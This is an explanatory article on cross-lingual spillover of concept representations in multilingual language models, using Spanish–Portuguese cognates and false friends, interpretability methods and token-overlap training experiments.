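# How concept representations carry over between related languages in multilingual models: Spanish, Portuguese and similar pairs

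## What it means for a Spanish concept to appear in Portuguese

A multilingual language model is a program that has learned to predict how text continues by training on many languages. It uses one set of learned numbers for all of them, and developers do not build separate parts for Spanish and Portuguese. A representation that a researcher finds in Spanish can therefore also appear in Portuguese, and a change made using Spanish can also affect Portuguese. This carryover from one language to another is called spillover.

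Suppose an investigator runs a multilingual model on Spanish sentences about dinner, such as "Mi madre preparó la cena" (my mother made dinner), and on English sentences about other subjects. One feature, a piece of the model's internal activity, is strong on the Spanish sentences and absent from the English ones. The investigator labels it DINNER, using capitals to show that the label refers to a meaning rather than a word. The same feature then activates on Portuguese text. It may represent the concept of dinner in both languages, but it may also be responding to the word "cena", which means "scene" in Portuguese, where the word for dinner is "jantar". The label remains a guess until the investigator checks which Portuguese sentences activate the feature.

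### Three explanations

The investigator may have found shared meaning, in which case the model encodes DINNER the same way whether the text has Spanish "cena", Portuguese "jantar" or English "dinner". The feature should then fire on all three, but not on a Portuguese sentence about a film scene, where "cena" means "scene".

Shared spelling would give a similar first impression. "Cena" is spelled the same in both languages, so the feature may respond to the letters whatever the Portuguese sentence is about. With most words, an investigator could not tell whether the feature was responding to spelling or meaning, because words that look alike in related languages tend to mean the same thing. The list of words that occur in both Dutch and English in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) has 2,806 that share form and meaning and 511 that share only form.

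The remaining explanation is that the model handles Spanish, Portuguese and the other Romance languages partly as a block, with features that respond to Romance text in general. The investigator in the example, who compared Spanish dinner sentences with English sentences about other things, could easily have picked up such a feature by mistake. In a subtler version, the Romance languages may share a code for DINNER that English and Chinese do not use. There is some evidence of grouping by family. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) compares the sets of neurons (single units of the network) that respond mainly to one language. The sets for Indonesian and Malay overlap strongly, and Italian, French and Portuguese also share neurons. However, the sets for Quechua and Swahili overlap too, which common descent cannot explain.

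More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model, or even of the same feature. The investigator needs to find out how much each contributes, which requires some idea of how the model computes the feature from the text.

### From text to features

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or special characters. The model then looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. A lower-case "cena" after a space yields the same token or tokens in Spanish, where it means dinner, as in Portuguese, where it means scene. The word therefore starts with the same vectors in both languages, and any difference between the two meanings has to come from the surrounding words.

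The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two components of these layers. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron processes the information at each position. In a model that generates text from left to right, attention can draw only on what came before. So in "Mi madre preparó la cena" the vector for "cena" can take up information from "preparó", and in Portuguese "O diretor gravou a cena" (the director shot the scene) it can take up information from "gravou". The vector that a layer outputs for a token is that token's hidden state at that layer. Llama 3.2 1B, the small model examined in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026), has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. After the last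 layer, the model converts the hidden state into a prediction of the next token.

Reading those numbers one at a time gets an investigator almost nowhere, since a single neuron typically takes part in many unrelated functions. Researchers look for directions instead. They approximate a hidden state *h* as a sum,

*h* ≈ *b* + *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …,

in which *b* is a constant vector, each *d* is a fixed direction and each *a* is the strength, zero or more, with which that direction is present. A feature is one of these directions, and it "fires" when its strength rises above zero. The usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite the model's activity so that only a few features out of many thousands are active at once. The rewriting loses something. For the final token of a prompt, Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*,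 measured a fidelity of 0.90 to 0.96 (1 would be perfect) in the model Gemma 3 4B, but only 0.26 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B. A feature that stays silent is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

People label a feature by reading the passages that activate it and deciding what those passages have in common. Early work of this kind found features that respond to the same concept in different languages. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to mentions of a city such as San Francisco in many languages, and to pictures of it.

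### Observing and intervening

Researchers can observe a representation by running text through the model and recording what becomes active. Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a prompt that asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Spelling cannot explain a match between English and Chinese, so this is fair evidence of shared meaning, at least for simple adjectives. But only 10 of the 27 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed the parts that contributed little to the answer, which shows that a feature can be active without having much effect on the answer.

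Intervening means changing the model's activity and watching the output. In the same prompts, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for "opposite" and added features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym in the prompt's language. This is much stronger evidence that the languages share a mechanism, although the researchers had to apply the new features at six times their natural strength.

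Activation patching, which requires no features, replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with a hidden state from another. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a prompt that asks for the French translation of the Estonian word for "skirt". The researchers patch in an average of hidden states for MILL, taken from prompts that translate from Spanish to English and from Polish to Russian. If the model then writes "moulin", French for "mill", the patch has changed the concept without changing the output language, which a representation of MILL tied to one language could not do. For most of the language pairs they tested, the model produced patched concepts correctly at least as often as it did in ordinary translation.

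Finding features that distinguish two closely related languages in a model's hidden state does not show that the hidden state determines which language the model writes. Qian and Scherrer looked for the difference between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and between Ukrainian and Russian, in Gemma's hidden state at the last token of a translation prompt. Fifty features captured 91 to 95% of the difference. Yet when they replaced that hidden state with one from a prompt for the sister language, the output switched language in only 6 to 7% of cases, compared with 0 to 3% without intervention. When the replacement came from a prompt for English instead, the output switched in 76% of cases at the same layer. They changed only one token position, so the choice between sister languages may depend on other positions.

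### Three meanings of "spillover"

The word covers at least three different findings, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

A Spanish concept can appear in Portuguese in the sense of **shared activity**, meaning that the same feature is active in both languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports 503 features shared by several of its 15 languages, out of about 2 million in Llama 3.2 1B. The method selects features by how their activity varies with language, so the count does not estimate how many concepts the languages have in common.

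An effect **carries over** when a change made in one language affects another. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), activating the neurons for a Romance or Germanic language improved results in other languages of the same family on every task. This is a carryover of general competence rather than of a particular concept. Language family doesn't fully explain the pattern, because some Romance and Germanic languages also improved when neurons for Sino-Tibetan languages were activated.

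An **intruding sense** is a word's meaning in one language that wrongly appears in the output of the other. A model that wrote "cena" for dinner in a Portuguese text would be making this mistake. When Körner and colleagues had the model EuroLLM translate single words from French to English, it copied "coin" (corner) as "coin". Older models also had trouble recognizing when similar-looking words differ in meaning. In *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025), LLaMA-2 classified 83% of cognate pairs correctly but only 55% of pairs that look alike and differ in meaning. BLOOMZ reached 90% on the latter, but only 22% on cognates and 10% on translations that look different, which is roughly what a model would score by answering "different meaning" nearly every time.

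An intruding sense is a narrower fault than language confusion, in which a model drifts into the wrong language altogether.

The French examples suggest that more shared activity brings fewer intruding senses. Without intervention, EuroLLM copied French "tour" into English unchanged, an error that came from shared spelling. When Körner and colleagues patched in a representation of the concept averaged over other languages, the model wrote "tower".

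### Why Spanish and Portuguese

Spanish and Portuguese both descend from the Latin of the Iberian Peninsula, and readers of one can often understand text in the other. *Intercompreensão de texto escrito por falantes nativos de português e de espanhol* (Henriques, 2000) tested 300 native speakers of each language, all first-year university students who had never studied the other. They understood between 58% and 94% of the written text, depending on the context.

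The figure most often cited for Spanish and Portuguese is a cognate share of 85%, which Martins and Dunn take from *From Spanish to Portuguese*, a 1971 course book by Jack Ulsh for the US Foreign Service Institute. Ulsh puts it more loosely, writing that "probably upwards of 85 percent" of Portuguese vocabulary has a cognate in Spanish. He counts any word that a learner would easily recognize, including pairs such as Portuguese "chover" and Spanish "llover" (to rain). Those two words begin with different letters and may share few tokens, so the 85% figure should not be used as a measure of token overlap. Some very common words look nothing alike in the two languages: "yesterday" is "ontem" in Portuguese and "ayer" in Spanish.

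All this makes the pair a hard case. For most of the vocabulary, meaning, spelling and family all predict that a Spanish feature will fire on Portuguese text, so an investigator learns very little when it does. Even whole sentences can be correct in both languages, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" (this document will be published this week), and Martins and Dunn built an experiment around such sentences. The same overlap makes the pair useful, because the exceptions are informative. "Cena", for example, is spelled the same in both languages but means "dinner" in Spanish and "scene" in Portuguese, where the word for dinner is "jantar". The overlap also affects human learners. The Foreign Service Institute found that most students who knew Spanish made better progress in Portuguese than students who didn't, but its book also repeats the common warning that it is difficult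 to keep Spanish out of one's Portuguese.

Spanish and Portuguese are closer in writing than in speech. In *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, Buitrago and Hernando (2026) compared recordings of the same bilingual people speaking different languages. Switching from Spanish to Portuguese moved a voice-recognition model's representation of the speaker by 0.785 on average, compared with 0.425 for Galician and 0.538 for Basque, which is not a Romance language.

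### The three-stage picture

Many researchers now hypothesize that a multilingual model works in three stages: early layers convert the input language into a shared concept space, middle layers process the meaning there, and late layers convert the result into the output language. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) ran parallel sentences in five languages through LLaMA3-8B and found that the hidden states started in separate clusters, moved closer together towards the middle layers and then separated again, though Japanese and Korean never fully joined the rest. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found highly similar features across languages, with language-specific processing in later layers, even in models trained without English. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026), training on Xhosa text alone recovered most of the improvement in translation that came from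 training on translated sentence pairs, as one would expect if translation runs through a shared space. Later evidence qualifies this account. Qian and Scherrer found that a default towards English takes effect just before the content does, at layers 16 and 17 of Gemma's 34, and that the model chooses between sister languages only around layer 24. Martins and Dunn could identify the language of a sentence from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, including the middle ones, so if the model has a shared space, the representations there still carry information about the language.

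The hypothesis makes a testable prediction about the dinner example. The vectors for Spanish "cena" and Portuguese "cena" start out identical and should diverge as the model incorporates context, while those for Spanish "cena" and Portuguese "jantar" should start out different and become similar in the middle layers.

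## Sorting Spanish and Portuguese words by spelling and meaning

One word cannot test that prediction, because a model's behavior with "cena" might be peculiar to that word. An investigator needs many word pairs, sorted by whether the Spanish and Portuguese spellings match and whether the meanings match. This gives four groups, shown here with the Spanish word first.

| | Same or similar form | Different form |
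|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "biblioteca" / "biblioteca" (library) | "ventana" / "janela" (window) |
| Different meaning | "polvo" (dust) / "polvo" (octopus) | "ventana" (window) / "polvo" (octopus) |

Pairs like "biblioteca" are the easiest to find and the least useful. Most of the evidence comes from pairs that share only a meaning, like "ventana" and "janela", or only a spelling, like Spanish and Portuguese "polvo". Unrelated pairs are needed as a baseline because a model's vectors tend to point in similar directions even for words with nothing in common. Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) measured 500 random pairs of tokens for this reason in *False Friends Are Not Foes*.

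Building several pairs from one Spanish word helps because it keeps the Spanish half of the comparison constant. For example, Spanish "cena" goes with Portuguese "cena" in one cell and with "jantar" in another. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* built its non-cognate pairs this way, by first collecting false friends and then looking up their translations.

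### Measuring spelling

Many word pairs are similar but not identical, so deciding whether they have the "same form" requires a measure of similarity. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer word gives a normalised distance from 0 (identical) to 1. Inserting an "i" turns Spanish "cadera" (hip) into Portuguese "cadeira" (chair). The longer word has seven letters, so the normalised distance is 1/7, or 0.14. Turning "ventana" into "janela" takes at least five edits, which gives 5/7, or 0.71.

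False friends can be closer in spelling than cognates. *A High Coverage Method for Automatic False Friends Detection* (Castro, Bonanata and Rosá, 2018) gives the example of the cognates "persona" and "pessoa" (person), which are two edits apart, and the false friends "afeitar" (to shave) and "afectar" (to affect), which are one apart.

Investigators should also keep accents when comparing spellings, because a language model receives them. Dinu, Uban and colleagues (2026) remove accents in *Measuring cross-language intelligibility between Romance languages with computational tools*. This is reasonable for a study of human readers, but it makes Spanish "policía" and Portuguese "polícia" (police) identical, although they differ in two of seven letters.

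Dinu and colleagues then combine form and meaning in a single score. If *S*_L is one minus the normalised edit distance and *S*_S is the similarity in meaning, their index is

*D* = *S*_S *S*_L (2 − *S*_S − *S*_L) / (1 − *S*_S *S*_L).

*D* equals the similarity in form when the meanings match perfectly, and the similarity in meaning when the forms are identical. A single score works for measuring how well speakers of one language understand another. For the four-cell list, however, the investigator should record form and meaning separately, because *D* would be low both for "ventana"/"janela", which differ in form, and for "polvo"/"polvo", which differ in meaning.

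### Measuring shared tokens

Two words that look alike may share few tokens. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle* scores a pair of words by dividing the number of distinct tokens that occur in both by the number that occur in either. The score is easy to work out by hand for ByT5, a Google model that reads text as bytes, because each unaccented letter is one token. "Ventana" contains the tokens v, e, n, t and a, and "janela" contains j, a, n, e and l. They share three of seven distinct tokens, which gives a score of 0.43.

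| Spanish / Portuguese | Relation | Edit distance | Shared tokens in ByT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| persona / pessoa | cognates (person) | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| llover / chover | cognates (to rain) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| afeitar / afectar | false friends (shave, affect) | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| cadera / cadeira | false friends (hip, chair) | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| cena / jantar | translations (dinner) | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| ventana / janela | translations (window) | 0.71 | 0.43 |
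| ayer / ontem | translations (yesterday) | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| ventana / polvo | unrelated | 1.00 | 0.13 |

Even the unrelated pair shares a token, the letter "v". The score also ignores order, so "policía" and "polícia" get a perfect 1.

Most models use longer pieces, which the tokenizer learns from a large body of text, so a frequent word often gets its own token while a rarer lookalike does not. Suppose a vocabulary contains "cadeira", "cad", "era", "jan", "nov" and "ela", and the tokenizer always takes the longest piece that fits. Portuguese "cadeira" becomes a single token and Spanish "cadera" becomes "cad" + "era", so two words that differ by one letter have no token in common. Portuguese "janela" becomes "jan" + "ela" and Spanish "novela" (novel) becomes "nov" + "ela", so they share the token "ela" by accident.

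Both effects probably occur in real models. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle* reports average token-overlap scores for English and Spanish across the tokenizers of five models: 0.22 for cognates, 0.40 for false friends and 0.01 for non-cognate translations. Cognates share fewer than a quarter of their tokens on average, and translations that look different still occasionally share one. The false friends score higher than the cognates because the researchers chose false friends that looked as similar as possible. If a model treated the two groups differently, the cause could be shared tokens rather than meaning. An investigator can avoid this problem by scoring every pair with the studied model's tokenizer and choosing cognates and false friends with similar scores.

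Researchers also measure overlap between whole languages. If *V*₁ is the set of distinct tokens in a Spanish collection of texts and *V*₂ the set in a Portuguese one, then *V*₁ ∩ *V*₂ is the shared vocabulary. Another measure is the share of running text that consists of shared tokens. It counts a token every time it occurs:

*F*₁ = (occurrences of shared tokens in the Spanish texts) / (all token occurrences in the Spanish texts).

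Counting distinct tokens can give a very different result from counting their occurrences, because a few very common tokens make up much of any text. Kallini and colleagues selected two groups of tokens shared by English and Spanish texts, one with similar meanings in both languages and one with dissimilar meanings. The groups were almost the same size, at 22,103 and 22,101 tokens, but the similar tokens made up 21% of the running English text and the dissimilar ones 77%. Obvious candidates for a similar "dissimilar" group in Spanish and Portuguese include "no", which means "not" in Spanish and "in the" in Portuguese, and "o", which means "or" in Spanish and "the" in Portuguese.

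A large shared vocabulary is also poor evidence that two languages are related. In the same study, English and Chinese texts shared 68% of the distinct tokens found in either, compared with 88% for English and Spanish. A token counts as shared even if it occurs only once in the other language's texts, perhaps in a quotation or a name. Shared tokens made up nearly all of the running English text but only 71% of the running Chinese text. A study of Spanish and Portuguese should report *F* in both directions and might ignore tokens that are very rare in one of the languages.

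### Deciding whether the meanings match

Meaning is harder to judge than spelling, and two people with good dictionaries will sometimes disagree. For *Friend or Foe?* (Uban, Dinu and colleagues, 2025), linguists labelled Romance word pairs by looking up each word in a monolingual and a bilingual dictionary, then checking how translators use it. They marked a pair as deceptive if the definitions did not overlap at all, as with Italian "salire" (to climb) and Spanish "salir" (to go out). They labelled pairs differently if the main meaning of one word was only a secondary meaning of the other, or if the words had the same definition but people used them differently. For example, Spanish "valija" means "suitcase", like Italian "valigia", but a Spaniard would normally say "maleta".

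Spanish and Portuguese have many of these in-between cases. "Abrigo" can mean "shelter" or "coat" in Spanish, but Castro and colleagues give only "shelter" for Portuguese. Portuguese has both "cena" and "ceia", a late supper, which comes from the same Latin word as Spanish "cena" and differs from it by one letter. Meaning can also vary by country. "Propina", which Castro and colleagues list as a false friend in their conference slides, is a tip in Spanish, usually a bribe in Brazil, and a tuition fee in Portugal.

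The simplest policy is to leave partial matches out of the four cells. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* excludes words such as "monster" from its experiment because Dutch "monster" can mean a monster or a sample. An investigator with enough words could keep the partial matches as a fifth group. A feature that tracks meaning should respond to "abrigo" in Portuguese sentences about shelter, and in Spanish sentences it should distinguish "abrigo" meaning shelter from "abrigo" meaning coat.

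When a word has several unrelated senses, it can seem far in meaning from its cognate even if they share one sense. Uban, Dinu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Lexical Semantic Change in Romance Languages*, found that Portuguese "flama" (flame) seems far in meaning from its Spanish cognate "llama". This is because "llama" is also the animal and a common form of the verb "to call". Example sentences solve this problem if someone checks which sense each sentence uses.

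The groups should also match in word class and frequency. Spanish "borracha" is an adjective meaning "drunk", while Portuguese "borracha" is a noun meaning "rubber", so a model could tell them apart by grammar alone. Among the Dutch and English false friends whose class the researchers had recorded, 4% were content words in one language and function words in the other, such as "met", a verb in English that means "with" in Dutch. Frequency matters because a model trains on more examples of common words, and its tokenizer is less likely to split them. When Castro and colleagues added word frequencies to a program that separates cognates from false friends, its accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, so frequency may also differ between the groups.

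### Published lists and automatic detection

Researchers can use existing lists of Spanish–Portuguese word pairs. Castro and colleagues used 710 pairs from an earlier study by Lianet Sepúlveda and Sandra Aluísio, of which 338 are cognates and 372 are false friends. About half of the 710 pairs have identical spelling. *Friend or Foe?* provides a much larger set of 4,018 cognate pairs, with a score for how far apart the two words in each pair are in meaning.

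The larger list takes its words from etymological dictionaries and counts any words with a common origin as cognates, whatever they mean now. It therefore leaves out words that look alike by chance, such as "polvo", which comes from the Latin for dust in Spanish and the Latin for octopus in Portuguese. Spanish and Portuguese "cena" also have different origins, since the Portuguese word comes from Latin "scaena", a stage. Some of the best test words have to come from elsewhere, such as a dictionary of false friends or a search for words that occur in both languages.

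A program can suggest candidates using word vectors, which represent each word by the words that appear near it in a large collection of texts. Castro and colleagues trained one set of vectors on the Spanish Wikipedia and another on the Portuguese one. They used known translations to learn a mapping from the Spanish vectors to the Portuguese ones. If the mapped vector for "persona" lands near "pessoa", the words are probably cognates. The mapped vector for "afeitar" lands far from "afectar" and close to "barbear", the Portuguese word for shaving. The program classified 77% of pairs correctly and covered 98% of the list. Looking the words up in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, gave 68% accuracy and covered only 55% of the list.

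Uban, Ciobanu and Dinu (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Measuring the Semantic Divergence of Cognates*, use a simpler rule. A pair counts as false friends if some other Portuguese word is closer to the Spanish word than its lookalike is. The difference between the two distances measures how false the pair is, so investigators can separate "hard" false friends, which have different meanings, from "soft" ones, which differ in nuance. The method reached 81% accuracy on the same 710 pairs, and 87% of the pairs it flagged were false friends.

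That last figure depends heavily on the list. More than half of the 710 pairs are false friends, a far higher share than one would find by collecting words that look alike. When Uban and colleagues applied the method to ordinary Spanish–Portuguese cognates and checked the results against WordNet, only 40% of the flagged pairs were false friends. WordNet is an imperfect reference, but a drop is expected, because when nearly every pair is a true cognate, even a small error rate on cognates produces many false alarms. *Friend or Foe?* used expert labels and still reports modest results for Spanish–Portuguese, with F1 scores (which balance missed cases against false alarms) of 59 to 64% depending on the method.

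### Letting a language model sort the list

Asking a language model which pairs have the same meaning would be convenient, but its answers can be biased towards one label. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle* tested five models in January 2025, using 420 word pairs for each of English–Spanish, English–French and English–German. The prompt gave eight worked examples, four with the same meaning and four with different meanings, and asked the model to label a new pair "True" or "False". BLOOMZ scored 90% on false friends, mostly because it was biased towards "False".

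The other models leaned the opposite way. Mistral scored 99% on cognates, 65% on non-cognate translations and 37% on false friends. If the average of the first two scores is weighted equally with the third, Mistral scores 60% overall and BLOOMZ 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. The bias was almost total when both words were spelled the same. For English and Spanish, all three LLaMA models answered "True" for every identically spelled pair, whether the words were cognates or false friends. This is partly because the prompt shows the model the same string twice without saying which language each word belongs to.

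Asking about one word at a time reduced the effect of spelling. When the researchers named the language and offered two definitions, LLaMA-3.1 chose correctly for 74% of Spanish cognates and 72% of Spanish false friends. It is therefore better to ask a model for each word's meaning separately and compare the answers, though an error rate above 25% is still too high for a test list.

These models are old by now. *Thank You, Stingray* (2024) tested models on false friends in sentences, and takes its title from "selamat pagi", which means "good morning" in Indonesian and "thank you, stingray" in Tagalog. More recently, in *When Similar Means Different*, Liang, Abo Mokh and Alhafni (2026) collected 1,858 pairs of similar words in Arabic and Hebrew and asked models to label each pair as true cognates, false friends or loanwords. GPT-5.4 was right on 86% of the cognates but only 47% of the false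 friends. DeepSeek-v4-pro was right on 92% of the cognates and 1% of the false friends, which looks like the reverse of BLOOMZ's problem. Arabic and Hebrew use different scripts, so shared letters cannot explain these errors.

Adding an example sentence for each word helped several of the stronger models tested by Liang and colleagues. Overall accuracy rose by 10 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 12.5 for Gemma-4-31B-IT, but fell by 13 for the smaller Aya-23-8B. In a version without loanwords, simple word vectors identified 62% of the false friends, compared with 36% for Qwen3.6-Plus, the model with the highest overall accuracy. But the vectors recognized only 62% of the cognates, compared with 94% for Qwen3.6-Plus. People also find cognates and false friends hard to tell apart. A second expert agreed with the first on 85% of a sample of both.

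Models released since then may do better, but an investigator should test a model before relying on it. Suppose 1,000 Spanish–Portuguese lookalikes include 900 cognates and 100 false friends, and a model sorts them with the success rates of Qwen3.6-Plus on Arabic and Hebrew. It would put about 36 of the false friends and 53 of the cognates in the false-friend cell. A feature that responded only to meaning would fire on both words of most pairs in that cell, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it responds to spelling. A model or a set of word vectors can shorten the search for candidates, but someone who knows both languages has to check each pair before it goes into the list.

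## What shared tokens do to a model during training

Spanish and Portuguese words that share tokens mostly share meanings too, which makes it hard to tell what the shared tokens contribute. If a feature for LIBRARY fires on "biblioteca" in both languages, the shared token may have led the model to learn one representation for both, or the model might have learned one anyway. Researchers cannot settle this by examining a finished model, so they train several models on the same text, change which tokens the two languages share, and compare how much each model carries over from one language to the other. They call it transfer when a skill, such as answering questions, carries over.

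### The dispute over token overlap, 2019–2023

Early studies disagreed about whether transfer needs shared tokens. Many examined BERT, a type of model that learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) reports how well a version trained on many languages could find names of people and places in one language after learning to do so in another. Scores were roughly flat over a wide range of token overlap, staying between 40% and 70% even for language pairs with almost no words in common.

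K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed the overlap altogether by shifting every character of English text to a different code. The resulting "Fake-English" had the grammar and word frequencies of English but no tokens in common with Spanish. They trained one model on English and Spanish and another on Fake-English and Spanish, then trained each on a reasoning task in its version of English and tested it in Spanish. The first scored 72.3% and the second 70.9%. Thoroughly shuffling the words in the training sentences lowered the score far more, to 62.5%. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, got a similar result for English paired with French, Russian and Chinese. Removing all shared tokens lowered scores by about one percentage point on average, while giving each language its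 own copy of the first six of the model's eight layers lowered them by 23.

Later studies found larger effects. *Overlap-based Vocabulary Generation Improves Cross-lingual Transfer Among Related Languages* (2022) reports that removing the token overlap between related languages cut scores from 58% to 17% for finding names and from 71% to 30% for classifying texts. *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček, 2023) found that more overlap went with better transfer in finding names and matching translated sentences, but with worse transfer in labelling parts of speech and grammatical relations.

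Word order might explain some of the disagreement. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) reports strong transfer without shared tokens when the two languages had the same word order. *Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and Haddadan, 2023), a review of this research, concludes that overlap matters most when word orders differ. It notes that the experiments that found little effect from overlap had mostly used languages with similar word orders.

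The studies also had trouble separating the effect of overlap from the effects of other token properties, such as frequency and how finely the tokenizer splits words. Sharing a very common token links much more text than sharing a rare one. Limisiewicz and colleagues removed overlap by giving each language its own tokenizer, but this also lengthened the average Spanish token from 3.88 characters under a shared tokenizer to 4.15. Any difference between the resulting models could come from the longer tokens rather than the lack of sharing.

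### Changing which tokens two languages share

Kallini and colleagues changed the token overlap between languages without changing how words are split. They used one existing tokenizer for all their text and altered only the numbers that identify the tokens. A model looks up a token's starting vector by its number, so two languages share a vector only if they use the same number.

Suppose the tokenizer has *N* tokens, numbered from 0 to *N* − 1, and *S* is the set of tokens that the researchers want the languages to share. English tokens keep their numbers. In the other language, a token with number *x* receives the new number

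*x*′ = *x* if the token is in *S*,
*x*′ = *x* + *N* if it is not.

The tokenizer in this experiment had about 250,000 tokens. Suppose "pie" is number 8,000. If "pie" is in *S*, English and Spanish both use 8,000, and training on either language changes the same vector. If it is not, Spanish "pie" ("foot") becomes 258,000 and gets its own vector, so nothing in the model's input shows that the two words are spelled alike.

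Kallini and colleagues compared four choices of *S*: all the tokens that occur in both languages, only those with similar meanings, only those with dissimilar meanings, and none. To rank the tokens by how similar their meanings were in the two languages, they ran 100 occurrences of each token in each language through XLM-R, an existing multilingual model. They averaged the hidden states for each language and measured how closely the two averages pointed in the same direction. The top half of the ranking became the high-similarity set and the bottom half the low-similarity set.

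For each setting, they trained six models, one for each pairing of English with another language, for a total of 24. Each model was the size of the smallest GPT-2, a model from 2019, with 85 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), not counting the token vectors, and trained on 6.6 billion tokens. Unlike BERT, these models predict text from left to right, as most current chatbots do.

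The main test was XNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Each model learned the task in English and was then tested in its other language. The table gives the accuracy for four of the six languages.

| Tokens shared with English | Spanish | German | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
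| All | 74.59 | 69.44 | 63.29 | 61.32 |
| High-similarity only | 73.99 | 69.98 | 60.42 | 61.14 |
| Low-similarity only | 74.55 | 69.30 | 55.87 | 49.40 |
| None | 42.67 | 35.01 | 36.35 | 32.93 |

Without shared tokens, accuracy in Spanish fell to 42.67%. The same model still scored 76.73% in English, so it had learned the task but transferred little of that ability to Spanish. In Arabic, the corresponding model did no better than guessing.

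In Spanish, shared tokens with similar meanings (high-similarity tokens) gave the same accuracy as low-similarity tokens, although they made up only 19% of the running text, compared with 67%. Arabic allows a fairer comparison, because the two sets covered 10% and 8% of the Arabic text. There the high-similarity tokens gave an accuracy 12 points higher, even though the low-similarity tokens covered much more of the English text. Shared meaning therefore seems to help a good deal, but a large enough quantity of less well-matched tokens can work as well. In a test of question answering, the low-similarity tokens even did better in Spanish, with 36% of answers exactly right compared with 32%.

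The low-similarity set is also less extreme than it sounds. It is the bottom half of a ranking, not a list of false friends, and may include many word fragments and words that differ only slightly in meaning. The same ranking of tokens shared by Spanish and Portuguese would probably place many true cognates in the bottom half.

### When a shared token brings different meanings together

Kallini and colleagues also examined the sixth of the models' 12 layers. For each pair of languages, they took the 500 shared tokens with the most similar meanings and the 500 with the least similar, and compared each token's average hidden state in one language with its average in the other. If a model represents meaning, tokens in the first group should have more similar average hidden states across the two languages than tokens in the second.

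When the languages shared all their tokens, tokens with the same meaning had more similar hidden states than tokens with different meanings. This was also true, by a smaller margin, when the languages shared no tokens, so the models had learned some correspondences from context alone. When the languages shared only the low-similarity tokens, the result reversed for Turkish, Chinese, Arabic and Swahili, and the two groups were about equal for Spanish and German.

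The reversal follows from where the vectors start. In this setting, a token that means different things in English and Turkish has the same starting vector in both, while a token that means the same thing has a separate vector in each language. The model has to use the surrounding words to separate the two meanings in the first case and to bring the two vectors together in the second. Kallini and colleagues suggest that context helps less with this when the languages are distant from each other.

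Spanish "polvo" (dust) and Portuguese "polvo" (octopus) could therefore have similar hidden states just because they start from the same vector. The similarity would be poor evidence that a model has confused the two meanings, and even weaker evidence that it has found something in common between them. A shared starting vector can't explain a match between "ventana" and "janela", the Spanish and Portuguese words for "window".

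### Predicting words in Dutch and English

*Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* describes a similar experiment with real false friends. The researchers trained four models on Dutch and English, using their list of "friends" (cognates and loanwords) and false friends to decide which identically spelled words would share a vector across the two languages. All of them did in the first model, only the friends in the second, only the false friends in the third, and none in the fourth. Names and punctuation shared vectors in all four.

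Each listed word was a single token, so differences in tokenization could not affect the results. To imitate a Dutch speaker who learned English later in life, the researchers used three times as much Dutch text as English and presented the Dutch first in each pass through the data.

They measured how well the models predicted a word using its surprisal, defined as

surprisal(*w*) = −log₂ *P*(*w* | context),

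where *P*(*w* | context) is the probability that the model gives to the word *w* after the preceding text. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4. Psychologists use surprisal as an estimate of reading effort, because people tend to read unexpected words more slowly.

The test sentences came in pairs that differed in one word. For cognates, an English sentence began "The residents dislike the" and continued with either "winter", which is also a Dutch word, or "prison", which is not. For false friends, a Dutch sentence began "De beelden van de" (the images of the) and continued with either "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch, or "kogel" (bullet). The researchers matched the two words in each pair for length and for frequency in the language of the sentence.

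Cognates had lower surprisal than their controls in the two models that gave them common vectors, but in neither of the other two. False friends were also easier to predict than their controls whenever they had common vectors, although the researchers had expected a common vector to make them harder to predict, since the word means something different in the other language. The advantage was about 2.6 bits, or roughly six times the probability.

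The likely cause is that shared tokens get more training. When Dutch "brand", which means "fire", and English "brand" have the same vector, every English sentence containing the word also trains the vector the model uses for the Dutch one. The test sentences gave few clues about the next word, so a model could do better simply by treating "brand" as a common word.

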